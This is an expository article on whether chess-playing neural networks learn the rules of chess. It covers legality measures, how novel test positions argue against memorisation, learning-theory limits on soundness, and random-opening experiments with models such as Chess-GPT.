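# Out-of-distribution play as a test of whether a chess model has learned the rules

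## Chess models and what it would mean for one to know the rules

Chess models are neural networks that learn to choose moves from large collections of recorded games. Most recent ones are transformers, the type of network used in current large language models. Their designers do not program the rules of chess into them, but the trained networks mostly produce legal moves. Researchers disagree about what the networks have learned. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) places this question within a wider argument about language models. Some researchers attribute the apparent competence of language models to surface statistics of the training text, others to an internal representation of the world that the text describes.

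Chess is convenient for testing whether a network has learned rules, because the rules are few and fixed and a short program can check any move against them. A network that has learned something that works like the rules should keep producing legal moves in positions unlike any in its training data, while one that has only stored moves should fail there.

### Which moves are legal

The international chess federation, FIDE, publishes the Laws of Chess. Players name each square by its file (a column, a to h) and its rank (a row, 1 to 8), so White's king starts on e1. A rook moves along a rank or file, a bishop along a diagonal, and a queen in any of these directions, each as far as the path is clear. The king moves one square in any direction. A knight moves two squares along a rank or file and one to the side, and it can jump over other pieces. A pawn moves one square forward, or two on its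 first move, provided the squares are empty, and it captures one square diagonally forward. No piece may land on a square that holds a piece of its own colour.

Whether castling or en passant is legal depends on earlier moves as well as the current board. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed. This is legal only if neither piece has moved before, no piece stands between them, and no enemy piece attacks the square where the king starts, the one it crosses or the one where it lands. When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it en passant, as though it had advanced only one square, but only on the very next move. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board must be promoted to a queen, rook, bishop or knight. The choice does not depend on which pieces have left the board, so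 a player can end up with three queens.

Every move must also obey the king-safety rule, which forbids leaving one's own king under attack. A player whose king is in check (already under attack) must therefore end the attack at once, and a pinned piece, meaning one that shields its king from an enemy piece, may not leave the line of attack. *PGN-Standard* (Edwards, 1994) gives an example. White has a king on e1 and knights on c3 and g1, Black has a bishop on b4, and d2 and e2 are empty. Both knights are a knight's move away from e2, but the knight on c3 is the only piece blocking the bishop's diagonal to the king. It cannot move, so only the knight on g1 can go to e2.

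The rules differ in how much of the board they involve. Apart from king safety, checking a knight's move requires looking only at its starting and destination squares. Checking a bishop's move also requires looking at every square in between. Checking king safety requires locating the king and every enemy piece that could reach it after the move. Under FIDE's definition, a piece attacks a square even when a pin stops it from moving there, so a pinned white knight on c3 still keeps the black king off d5.

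### How a network learns to predict moves

Training begins with a network with random numerical weights. The network reads the start of a recorded game and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training program then computes a penalty, or loss, of −log P(a | s), where s is the game so far and a is the move the player actually made next. The loss is close to zero when the network gave that move a probability close to one, and it grows as that probability falls. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this process over millions of moves.

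*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) splits each move into a starting square and an ending square, so its network makes two predictions per move from a vocabulary of 77 symbols. Karvonen's network predicts one character at a time out of 32. Neither set-up prevents the network from outputting a diagonal rook move.

The method does not need the rules, and Karvonen withheld them deliberately to mimic the way language models learn from ordinary text. The network then has to infer legality from statistical patterns in the game records. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), this leaves it prone to illegal moves when play departs from the training data.

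Inferring the rules from game records is hard because the records contain only moves that somebody chose to play. An illegal move and a legal blunder that no competent player would make both have a frequency near zero. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that next-move training on high-quality games does not let a model distinguish the two. This problem is clearest for a single position. Many positions together provide some evidence, because a knight move that loses in one game may win in another, while a rook never moves diagonally in any game.

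### Move lists and boards

A move-list model takes only the moves so far as input, while a board-input model takes the position itself. The table shows one short opening in the notations researchers use for the two kinds of model.

| Notation | The position after White's second move |
|---|---|
| PGN moves | `1. e4 c5 2. Nf3` |
| UCI moves | `e2e4 c7c5 g1f3` |
| FEN | `rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` |

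PGN, Portable Game Notation, is the usual format for storing games. It gives the piece and its destination, so Nf3 is a knight move to f3. Pawn moves have no piece letter. UCI, the Universal Chess Interface, is a protocol that lets chess programs communicate. *UCI (=universal chess interface)* (Meyer-Kahlen) describes its move format, which gives the starting square and the destination, with an extra letter for a promotion (e7e8q).

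The choice of notation affects what a model has to work out. Given Nf3 in PGN, it must find the square the knight came from, while given g1f3 in UCI, it must have tracked that the piece on g1 was a knight. PGN also contains hints about king safety that UCI lacks. It marks checks with a plus sign, and in the pinned knight example it records the other knight's move as Ne2, without specifying which knight, because only one can legally go there.

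The first field of a FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) string lists the board's ranks from the eighth to the first, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. Thus `2p5` is a rank with two empty squares, a black pawn on the c-file and five more empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move (`b` for Black), the castling rights (`KQkq` if both sides may still castle on either side), whether the last move was a two-square pawn advance (`-` if it was not), the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. FEN therefore includes the history that castling and en passant require. It does not record earlier positions, so a model that reads only FEN cannot detect that a position is occurring for the third time, as Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale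 Transformers*. This affects draws but not which moves are legal.

A list of moves contains the same information in a less convenient form. Stöckl (2021) observes in *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess* that the preceding moves are enough to reconstruct the board, so in principle a move-list model could give every legal move a positive probability and every illegal move a probability near zero. To do so, it has to track whose turn it is and where every piece stands, and apply the rules to that position. An illegal move can come from a failure to track the position or a failure to apply the rules.

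An illegal move sometimes suggests whether the model lost track of the board or never learned the rule. Toshniwal and colleagues give the example of a game that begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6. They then prompt the model with f1, where White has a bishop, and the model predicts the ending square. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the model outputs g1, which no bishop could reach from f1, it has probably lost track of which piece is on f1. An output of g2, where a white pawn stands, is more ambiguous. The model may have lost track of the pawn, or it may never have learned that a piece cannot land on its own side's pieces. A board-input model removes most of this ambiguity because its input includes the pawn on g2.

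Board-input models also tend to learn from a different source, a chess engine. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million games on Lichess, an online chess server, and labelled each with the move that Stockfish preferred. Stockfish is a very strong chess engine, a program that searches possible continuations and evaluates the resulting positions. In one of their training schemes, behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict Stockfish's move from the board. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained their model the same way in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). Every label is a legal move, but the network never receives the list of legal moves from which Stockfish chose.

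### What a well-playing model might contain

Such a network could have learned broadly one of three things. The simplest is a lookup table, which stores positions or move sequences from the training data with an answer for each, and has no answer for anything else. This would be enough to play legal and even excellent moves in well-known openings.

A network might instead contain a collection of local patterns, which are regularities that use a few squares or recent moves and are right in most positions but not all. An example is "A knight on c3 may go to e2 unless a white piece is there." This pattern applies to countless positions that the network has never seen, so it does far more than a lookup table could, but it fails in Edwards's example because it doesn't account for the bishop on b4. Toshniwal and colleagues raise this possibility for blocked paths and checks, which they think a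 network may be "mimicking" from its training data without having learned a general algorithm.

The most demanding candidate is a model of the rules, an internal procedure that yields the legal moves in any position, seen or unseen. It need not resemble FIDE's text. Balogh and Jelasity treat the true rules as a function W that takes a sequence of moves and returns the set of legal continuations. A network with a model of the rules would have some means of computing W. It would exclude moving the pinned knight from c3 to e2 for the same reason it excludes any other move that exposes the king.

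A network could combine these. For example, it could have memorised the main openings, handle knight moves exactly, and rely on local patterns for pins.

To tell the candidates apart, researchers look at where the test positions come from. In-distribution positions come from the same kind of games or positions as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) positions are of a kind that rarely or never appears in it. A position can be new without being OOD. A game between ordinary players tomorrow may reach a board nobody has seen before, but it will be the same sort of board as millions of others.

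Whether a board counts as OOD also depends on the training set. Mészáros and colleagues removed from their training data every board with more pieces of one type than a side starts with, such as three white queens, and every board where a side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These boards are legal, and promotion produces them in real games, but they are OOD for this model because the researchers removed them. A jumble of pieces that results from random moves is OOD for a model trained on human games but not for one trained on random games, as some of Balogh and Jelasity's models were.

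### Legal moves and good moves

Playing legally and playing well are separate abilities. A program that picks at random among the legal moves never breaks a rule but plays terribly. A network can play very well without showing that it would follow the rules on its own. Ruoss and colleagues use ordinary code to list the legal moves at each turn, and the network's predictions only decide among them, so the strength of their models doesn't show whether they would play legally without the list. Mészáros and colleagues don't restrict their model to legal moves in this way.

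The basic measure of legality is the legal-move rate, the share of a model's proposed moves that are legal. UCI notation has 1,968 possible moves and a typical position allows about 30, so random guessing would produce a rate of roughly 1.5 percent. Near 100 percent, small differences matter because errors add up over a game. If its errors are independent, a model with a rate of 99 percent would get through 40 of its own moves without an illegal one only about two times in three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). Researchers also count illegal moves differently. Mészáros and colleagues judge a single move in each test position, whereas Kaggle's Game Arena, a public competition that *Mixture of Masters* describes, allows three retries before the model forfeits the game.

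Strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating, which is computed from game results. A player rated D points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point, so a 200-point lead predicts about 0.76 points per game. Ratings are only meaningful within the pool of players that produced them. For example, the largest model of Ruoss and colleagues has a Lichess rating almost 600 points higher against humans than against other programs.

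Researchers use the chess engine Stockfish to judge single moves. Mészáros and colleagues check whether the model's move is among the engine's top one, three, five or ten choices. Another common measure is centipawn loss, the amount by which a move worsens the engine's evaluation of the position compared with the engine's best move. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. If the best move keeps a player 50 centipawns ahead and the move played leaves that player 100 behind, the loss is 150.

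The same centipawn loss can matter more or less depending on the position. Ruoss and colleagues convert an evaluation of c centipawns into a winning chance with the formula 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208 c)) percent. Dropping from an even position to 100 centipawns behind lowers the winning chance by about nine percentage points, while dropping from 1,100 ahead to 1,000 ahead lowers it by less than one. An illegal move has no centipawn loss, since it leads to no position that the engine could evaluate. A model's average loss over its legal moves can therefore be low even if it also made many illegal moves.

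## Why new positions rule out a lookup table, and what they leave open

A lookup table works only for positions it has stored, so how much a test on new positions can prove depends on how many positions chess has and how soon a game reaches one that is not in the training data.

### Games and positions against training sets

White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 possible games after one move each. *Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply*, in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), continues the count to 15 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Many of these games reach the same position by different routes, which is called transposition. For example, e2e4 c7c5 g1f3 and g1f3 c7c5 e2e4 lead to the same position. Bean (2003), in *Number of distinct chess positions after n plies*, counts each position once, treating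 identical boards as different only if they differ in castling rights or in an available en passant capture. OEIS's *Number of chess positions that can be obtained in exactly one way* counts the positions that only one sequence of moves can produce.

| Half-moves | Possible games | Distinct positions | Positions with only one move order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 197,281 | 72,078 | 9,825 |
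| 6 | 119 million | 9.4 million | 312,000 |
| 8 | 85 billion | 988 million | 12 million |
| 11 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 726 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 15 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | – | – |

Balogh and Jelasity's largest training set of human games contains 16 million. Three moves by each side can produce seven times that many different games. The behavioural-cloning data of Ruoss and colleagues contain 528 million positions, roughly half the number that can arise after four moves by each side.

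The total number of positions is far larger. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put it at roughly 10⁴³, using the formula 64!/(32! (8!)² (2!)⁶). This counts the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares, treating each side's eight pawns as interchangeable, along with the two pieces in each pair of rooks, knights and bishops. Gourion (2021), in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion*, points out that the formula leaves out every position in which a capture or a promotion has occurred, but includes many pawn arrangements that no game could produce.

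*The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) gives a better estimate. Tromp constructed a set of about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ positions that contains every legal one and drew two million of them at random. For each, Tromp and several collaborators either found a game that leads to it or proved that none exists. About 5.5 percent of the sample was legal, which gives an estimate of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Ruoss and colleagues' training data contains about one in 10³⁶ of them.

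That comparison is a little unfair, because most of the 10⁴⁴ positions would look bizarre to a chess player. Gourion proved that fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ arrangements of the pieces can arise without a promotion. Even allowing for the side to move, castling and en passant, nearly all legal positions therefore require at least one promotion, and often several. Gourion's figure is only an upper bound, but it better reflects the chess that people play and still exceeds the 528 million training positions by a factor of more than 10²⁸.

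### When a game leaves the record

Because players return to the same openings, these totals don't show how soon an actual game reaches a new position. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) simulated 50 games in which both sides always chose one of Stockfish's three top-rated moves. They looked up every position in the Lichess Masters database, which contains more than 2.7 million games played since 1952 by players rated 2,200 or higher. The share of positions found in the database was high at first but fell quickly, and new positions were common after about move nine. The share was lowest around move 30, when about 20 pieces remained on the board, and began to rise again around move 49.

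Coverage rises late in the game because Pleiss and colleagues counted a position as covered if it appeared in the database or had at most seven pieces. They included the latter because complete tablebases exist for those positions. A tablebase is a literal lookup table that stores the precomputed result of every position with a given number of pieces. A model may not have trained on one, and even a model that did would probably have seen any given endgame position only a few times, because each position occurs in the tablebase only once.

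Fifty games are a small sample, and the master games stand in for the unpublished training data of the commercial language models that Pleiss and colleagues went on to test. Individual games can also stay in known positions much longer, since the established moves in some popular openings run past move thirty.

Researchers who have the training data can measure the overlap directly. Ruoss and colleagues took 1,000 Lichess games from the month after their training games and found that 14.7 percent of the boards were in their largest training set, mostly boards from very early in the game. They had removed duplicate boards, which are also mostly early ones, so the share in a typical game would be somewhat higher. Most boards in an ordinary game are still not in the training set.

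### The likelihood ratio

A network with a model of the rules would always propose a legal move in a position missing from its training data. A lookup table has no entry for such a position and needs a fallback, such as a random UCI move, which is legal about 1.5 percent of the time (30 in 1,968). A legal move is therefore about 66 times as likely from a model of the rules as from a lookup table with this random fallback.

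By Bayes' theorem, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The table's guesses are independent, so n legal moves in n new positions multiply the odds in favour of the model of the rules by 66 to the power n. Someone who initially thought the table a million times more likely would favour the model of the rules by about 19 to 1 after four such moves.

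One illegal move would refute a perfect model of the rules, so a fair comparison should allow for occasional errors. If a network with a model of the rules errs in 1 percent of positions, each legal move multiplies the odds that it has a model rather than a lookup table by about 65, and each illegal move divides them by about 98. An illegal move then cancels slightly more than one legal move, so a network that plays legal moves 90 percent of the time would still be overwhelmingly unlikely to be a table.

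Ruoss and colleagues normally have their networks choose from a list of legal moves, but for one check they removed this restriction and tested 1,000 boards from each of three sources. The behavioural-cloning network proposed a legal move on 99.5 percent of boards from ordinary games and 99.6 percent of boards from chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle boards were in the largest training set. A table that stored that entire set and guessed on all other boards would propose a legal move on about 16 percent of the ordinary boards and 3 percent of the puzzle boards.

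The same check shows why a low legal-move rate is poor evidence that a model is a lookup table. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict the value of a given move, and the largest of these plays at grandmaster level against humans when it chooses from a list of legal moves. Without the list, their value-predicting network chose a legal move on only 0.5 percent of ordinary boards, which is worse than random guessing. Its training data contained values for legal moves only, so training never lowered its estimates for illegal ones. The low rate comes from the missing training data, and is little evidence of whether the network had memorised positions.

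The table could have a better fallback, such as playing the move stored for the most similar position. If this produced a legal move half the time, each legal move would only double the odds against the table, but 20 in a row would multiply them by about a million. To escape this argument, the fallback would have to produce legal moves nearly always. Its success would then depend mostly on whatever adapts old answers to new positions, and the hypothesis would no longer be a lookup table as defined here.

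### A table with every position in it

The likelihood argument assumes that the table lacks an entry for the test position. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table with no missing entries. The programmers of Block's machine have written down every sensible conversation up to a fixed length. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins like the conversation so far and outputs the next line. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because its programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

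Since 2014, a chess game has ended automatically after 75 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, which makes chess finite, according to a comment in OEIS. A complete table with one legal move for every position therefore exists as a mathematical object. The table would never give an illegal move, so no test of its moves could distinguish it from a model of the rules. The likelihood ratio between the two would be 1 in every position, however unusual.

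The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. Shannon considered a "dictionary" listing the correct move for each chess position, but rejected it as unfeasible because he thought it would need 10⁴³ entries. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, so the reply does not refute his conclusion about intelligence in general. But it is decisive for an actual network. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues has 270 million parameters, which can hold fewer than 10¹⁰ bits at 32 bits each, while a table of all legal positions would need more than 10⁴⁴ entries.

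The argument from size is weaker against a table that covers only the training data. The network can store about 8.6 billion bits, or 16 bits for each of the 528 million training positions, and picking one move out of 30 takes only about five bits, so storage limits alone cannot rule out that the network has memorised its training answers. The evidence against memorisation comes from its legal moves in positions outside the training set. The argument from size also fails for endgames with seven or fewer pieces, for which people have built the complete table.

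The two arguments make a lookup table unlikely. A table of the training data would fail on new positions, and a table of all positions would not fit in the network. Whatever produces the legal moves must be much smaller than a list of the positions it handles. Either a model of the rules or a collection of local patterns would be small enough.

### What counts as new

How much a legal move proves also depends on how the test position is new. The mildest case is a new sequence of moves. The game no longer matches any game in the training data, but it may still transpose into a position that the data contain. This can easily happen, because after 11 half-moves there are about 2,900 possible games for every distinct position, and fewer than 0.3 percent of positions have only one possible move order. Karvonen's observation that his network played games absent from its training data is about new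 sequences, not necessarily new positions.

New sequences are enough to rule out a table of move sequences, but not a network that reconstructs the current board from the moves and then looks up a move stored for that board. Such a network would have learned to track the pieces, which is substantial, but it would not need to be able to work out which moves are legal in a position it had not stored.

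A model can't rely on a lookup table to play a new position, but researchers need to define "new" carefully. A FEN string includes move counters, so a table indexed by complete strings would have no entry for a familiar board that occurred at a different move number. A sensible test for novelty ignores these counters and compares the placement of the pieces, the side to move, and the castling and en passant rights.

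Most new positions still resemble old ones. Two positions may differ only in whether a pawn stands on a2 or a3, and this may not affect the moves of any piece on the other side of the board. Ruoss and colleagues describe their puzzle boards as highly out-of-distribution. Nearly all of these boards are new, and they contain more tactics than usual, but Lichess takes its puzzles from games people have played, so the pawns and pieces stand in familiar kinds of places.

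A new kind of position breaks these regularities as well. To separate the two cases, Pleiss and colleagues first make ten random legal moves for each side, reaching positions that are missing from the master database but retain some familiar structure. They then create less familiar boards by placing the kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random squares. They argue that a player who has learned the rules should not break them more often on such boards, because the same rules apply to every position. If a network's legal-move rate falls sharply as the boards become stranger, the network was probably relying on regularities of ordinary play.

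Randomly placed boards differ from ordinary ones in material and tactics as well as in familiarity, a complication that Pleiss and colleagues partly acknowledge. Their procedure ensures that the side that has just moved is not in check, but the side about to move can be. If a model plays legal moves less often on these boards, the cause could therefore be their unfamiliarity or a larger share of checks and pins. Pleiss and colleagues propose future work comparing familiar and unfamiliar boards with the same number of legal moves, which would help separate these explanations.

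### Where local patterns and the rules disagree

A small table of local patterns can work surprisingly well. The 1,968 UCI codes consist of 1,456 moves along a rank, file or diagonal, 336 knight moves and 176 promotions. For each code, the table could list a condition on the squares involved, like the earlier pattern for a knight move from c3 to e2. The longest conditions, such as the one for a rook move from a1 to a8, involve only eight squares.

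These 1,968 conditions cover every position, including new ones. Apart from castling and en passant, which depend partly on earlier moves, they fail only because they ignore whether a move leaves the player's own king under attack. Chess programmers call moves that pass such conditions pseudo-legal. Many chess programs generate these moves first and then discard the illegal ones.

In a position with no check and no pinned piece, every pseudo-legal move by a piece other than the king is legal, leaving aside en passant. A network that had learned only the conditions for pseudo-legal moves could therefore make hundreds of legal moves in new positions. If a set of local patterns produces a legal move 99.5 percent of the time, 100 legal moves in a row are only weak evidence for a perfect model of the rules, with a likelihood ratio of less than 2 to 1. The behavioural-cloning network's score of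 99.5 percent on ordinary boards is strong evidence against a lookup table, but such patterns would produce the same score.

Progress requires positions where the patterns and the rules give different answers:

- When the king is in check, most pseudo-legal moves are usually illegal. Suppose there are 30 of them and only three end the check. Patterns that ignored the check and chose among the 30 at random would be right a tenth of the time, so each legal move would favour the rules by 10 to 1. Three such positions would be more informative than 1,000 ordinary ones.
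- A pinned piece has moves that look normal on the squares they involve, like the knight's move to e2 in Edwards's example.
- A king may not step onto an attacked square, so its moves depend on enemy pieces that may be at the other end of the board.
- En passant can expose a king even when neither pawn is pinned. Put a white king on a5, a white pawn on b5 and a black rook on h5, and let Black's pawn advance from c7 to c5. If White captures it en passant, both pawns leave the fifth rank at once and the rook attacks the king.

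Pleiss and colleagues give an example of this kind of failure. White is in check and has a pawn on b7, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, tries to promote the pawn without dealing with the check.

A network that scores well on these positions may still be relying on a more elaborate set of patterns rather than the rules. For example, it might have learned that the reply to a check usually moves the king or captures the checking piece. This would handle many checks, but not those where the player must block the line of attack. A tester could add positions that require a block, but someone who thinks the network uses local patterns could then propose another pattern to explain its success on those. Each added test can rule out a particular set of patterns, but not all possible sets.

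King safety can be determined with a limited number of tests, covering the eight lines leading to the king, the squares from which a knight could attack it, and the squares next to it. A network that performed all of these tests correctly would have a model of the rules, even if it performed them separately and had no single component corresponding to "check". Networks can fall well short of this. Balogh and Jelasity cite research which found that a network trained on the board game Othello had a fragmented implicit model of the game. The difference between patterns and rules is therefore partly one of degree, and it depends on whether there are still positions where the patterns fail.

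### Soundness and what examples can teach

Balogh and Jelasity define the standard that allows no exceptions. Let M be a model that assigns probabilities to moves, and let m be its decoding policy, which chooses one move from those probabilities, for example by always taking the most probable. As before, W(s) is the set of legal moves after the move sequence s. The model is sound if m(s) is in W(s) for every legal sequence s that leaves at least one legal move.

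Soundness is much easier to disprove than to establish because it covers every legal sequence. One illegal move after a legal sequence is enough to disprove it, which is why Balogh and Jelasity deliberately search for such sequences. Success on a sample only limits the error rate on similar positions. If a model makes no errors in n independently drawn positions, its error rate on positions of that kind is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 positions. A model that erred in only one legal position in a billion would still break the rules in more than 10³⁵ positions.

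Soundness is also a weaker property than knowledge of all the rules. Shannon describes a very poor strategy that numbers the legal moves in some standard way and always plays the first. A model that always produced that move would be sound, even if it could not distinguish other legal moves from illegal ones. A model that never captured en passant would also play legally, except in the rare positions where that is the only legal move. To detect such gaps, a tester would need to examine the probabilities of moves the model does not choose. A model that allows all legal moves and no others is both sound and complete.

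Whether examples alone can teach so much is an old question in learning theory, and Balogh and Jelasity cite two results about it. Both treat a language as a set of valid strings, which in chess would be the legal games. In Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), a learner receives valid strings one at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every regular language, meaning every language a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

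Valid examples never show directly that something is forbidden. A version of chess could prohibit one particular promotion in one particular position. If no training game contains that promotion, the data fit this version as well as they fit ordinary chess. A learner that assumes ordinary chess may then allow a forbidden move, but one that accepts only what it has seen will never learn the full game. However, Gold's theorem applies to learners that must be able to learn any of an enormous range of languages. Examples could be enough if the learner only had to choose from a short list of possible rule sets.

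In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan require a learner only to produce new valid strings, not to identify the language. They proved that for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one, some algorithm will, after finitely many examples, produce only valid strings that it has not seen. It can do this by generating only from a part of the language that it can be sure of.

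Balogh and Jelasity therefore treat soundness as the most one can hope for from training on samples. The second result implies that a chess model could in principle become sound by training on games. It does not show that ordinary transformer training finds such an algorithm, and in general gives no limit on the number of examples needed.

### Does robustness require a world model?

Another line of theory considers how agents behave when conditions change, which seems closer to an out-of-distribution test. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it performs well under a sufficiently large range of changes to that environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives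 a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the environment.

The result covers local interventions, which change a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, and random mixtures of these. Except in some finely tuned cases, if the agent makes the best decision under every such mixture, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the utility. If the agent falls short of the best utility by at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ.

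The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. As a simplified example, suppose a treatment costs 1 unit and brings a benefit of 10 to a patient who has a disease. An intervention cures some patients in advance, so only a fraction p of those with the disease still have it. A doctor who knows p should treat everyone as long as 10 × p × q is greater than 1, where q is the original frequency of the disease. If the doctor stops treating when p falls below 0.5, an observer who did not know q can work out that it is 0.2.

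The assumptions of Richens and Everitt's theorem do not fit chess well, so the theorem gives little support to the conclusion that a network that plays legally on unfamiliar boards must have a model of the rules. They require the best policy to depend on how often different states of the environment occur. In a legality test, the network is given the board, or a list of moves that determines it, and the legal moves depend only on that board, so the same policy is best however common or rare each board is. They also assume that the utility function is known, but in a legality test the utility function contains the rules.

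The theorem also requires good decisions under all local interventions on all the relevant variables, while a chess experiment tries only a few kinds of unusual board. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. They assume that the agent knows what has changed, which does not weaken the result, because adapting to an unknown change is harder. They also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This is reasonable for a single move that a program marks as legal or illegal, but not for a whole game.

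Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the approach to agents that act over many steps. Their agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and achieves it with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. They showed how to use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). The estimate improves as the agent masters longer sequences. They also proved that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes places no useful bound on these probabilities.

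A test that judges one move at a time is closer to this last case than to the long sequences of goals. Chess also violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, since captured pieces do not return and pawns cannot move backwards. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the other conditions, including the requirement that the agent observe everything, and needs only goals built from two different sub-goals. Its agents still pursue goals over many steps, and it is not obvious that a network trained only to predict the next move does this.

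Even where their assumptions hold, these theorems concern the information in an agent's policy. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an observer could calculate one from the other. A table listing the right decision for every situation would also meet this condition, so the theorems alone cannot show that an agent computes its answers with an internal procedure.

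## Games that leave the training data: random openings

Researchers can test a move-list model beyond its training games in two main ways. They can withhold certain games during training and test the model on them, or they can train it on ordinary games and begin each test with a random opening, in which a program picks the first moves at random from the legal ones.

### A missing opening in Othello

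The best-known experiment that withheld games used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and every move must trap at least one enemy disc between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of the squares played. They then gave it the beginnings of games outside the training set and checked whether the move it rated most probable was legal. That move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

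Black has four possible first moves in Othello. To find out whether the network had memorised its training games, Li and colleagues trained it on a new set of 20 million games that left out one of these moves, C5, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate in the test was still only 0.02 percent.

The result rules out the possibility that the model relies on a table of move sequences, because such a table would have no entry for any of these games. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar boards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test boards could also have arisen in training by transposition, for example when Black played C5 later. The training games were also random, so the boards in the withheld games were of the same general kind as those in training.

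### Early results in chess

Toshniwal's group and Stöckl both tested chess models on unfamiliar games in 2021. They trained their models on far fewer games than later researchers did, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but later models still make some of the same kinds of error.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained their network on 200,000 games and tested it on 1,000 sequences of 51 to 100 moves that did not occur in those games. Given the starting square of the player's next move, the network predicted a legal ending square 97.7 percent of the time. When the researchers instead gave it the square of another piece that could legally move, the figure fell to 91.9 percent. These prompts were further from the training data because the player had chosen not to move that piece, which sometimes had no sensible moves.

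Training on more games almost eliminated moves that a piece of the named type can never make, such as a diagonal move by a rook. When the prompt named the piece the player had chosen to move, the network made 168 such errors in 1,000 predictions after training on 15,000 games, but only one after training on 200,000. Errors involving blocked paths fell more slowly, from 48 to 10, and moves that left the king under attack fell from 40 to 12. The network had particular trouble when the king was in check and the prompt named a different piece. Among the prompts for pieces that the player had not moved, it got 16 of 33 such cases wrong.

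Stöckl used random openings as the hardest of three tests. The networks continued games from common openings, from positions ten moves into games outside the training set, and from positions reached by ten random moves. Stöckl counted how many legal moves they produced before the first illegal one. After the random moves, the networks averaged only a few legal moves. A model whose moves are legal 80 percent of the time would average four. Training on more games, up to 2.2 million, helped, but larger networks were not clearly better. Stöckl drew each move at random from the more likely candidates instead of always taking the most probable one, which makes illegal moves more common.

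### Chess-GPT in ordinary games

Li and colleagues' Othello network had also done worse when trained on human games. Its error rate was 5.17 percent after training on about 110,000 championship games instead of random ones. Karvonen suspected that the sample was too small, and trained two chess networks, known as Chess-GPT, on 16 million human games from Lichess. One has 25 million parameters in eight layers, and the other has 50 million in 16.

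The smaller network made legal moves 99.6 percent of the time and the larger one 99.8 percent. Against Stockfish at level 0, its weakest setting, the smaller network scored 46 percent and the larger one 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Karvonen estimates this level of Stockfish at about 1,300 Elo.

Karvonen also checked whether Chess-GPT was replaying memorised games by searching the training data for 100 randomly chosen games it had played. By the tenth turn (20 moves in total), every game had diverged from all the training games. In the blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen calls this unsurprising, given the number of possible chess games.

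The check shows that the network was not simply repeating recorded games, and memorised openings cannot explain its legal-move rate either. If a game lasts 40 turns and all of the larger network's illegal moves come after turn ten, an overall rate of 99.8 percent would still mean that about 99.7 percent of its moves in the last 30 turns were legal.

However, ordinary games between Lichess players also usually leave the training data by turn ten and remain in-distribution, so leaving the data does not test the network on unfamiliar kinds of position. The opponent's moves can also take a game out of the training data, whatever the network plays.

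### Strength after 20 random moves

In a harder test, Karvonen began each game with 20 random moves and then had the network play on against Stockfish level 0. Over 5,000 games, the larger network's win rate was 16.7 percent, compared with 69.6 percent from the normal starting position. By the Elo formula, this is a drop of about 420 points. (The second figure differs from the earlier 64 percent, which came from games with a different limit on Stockfish's search.)

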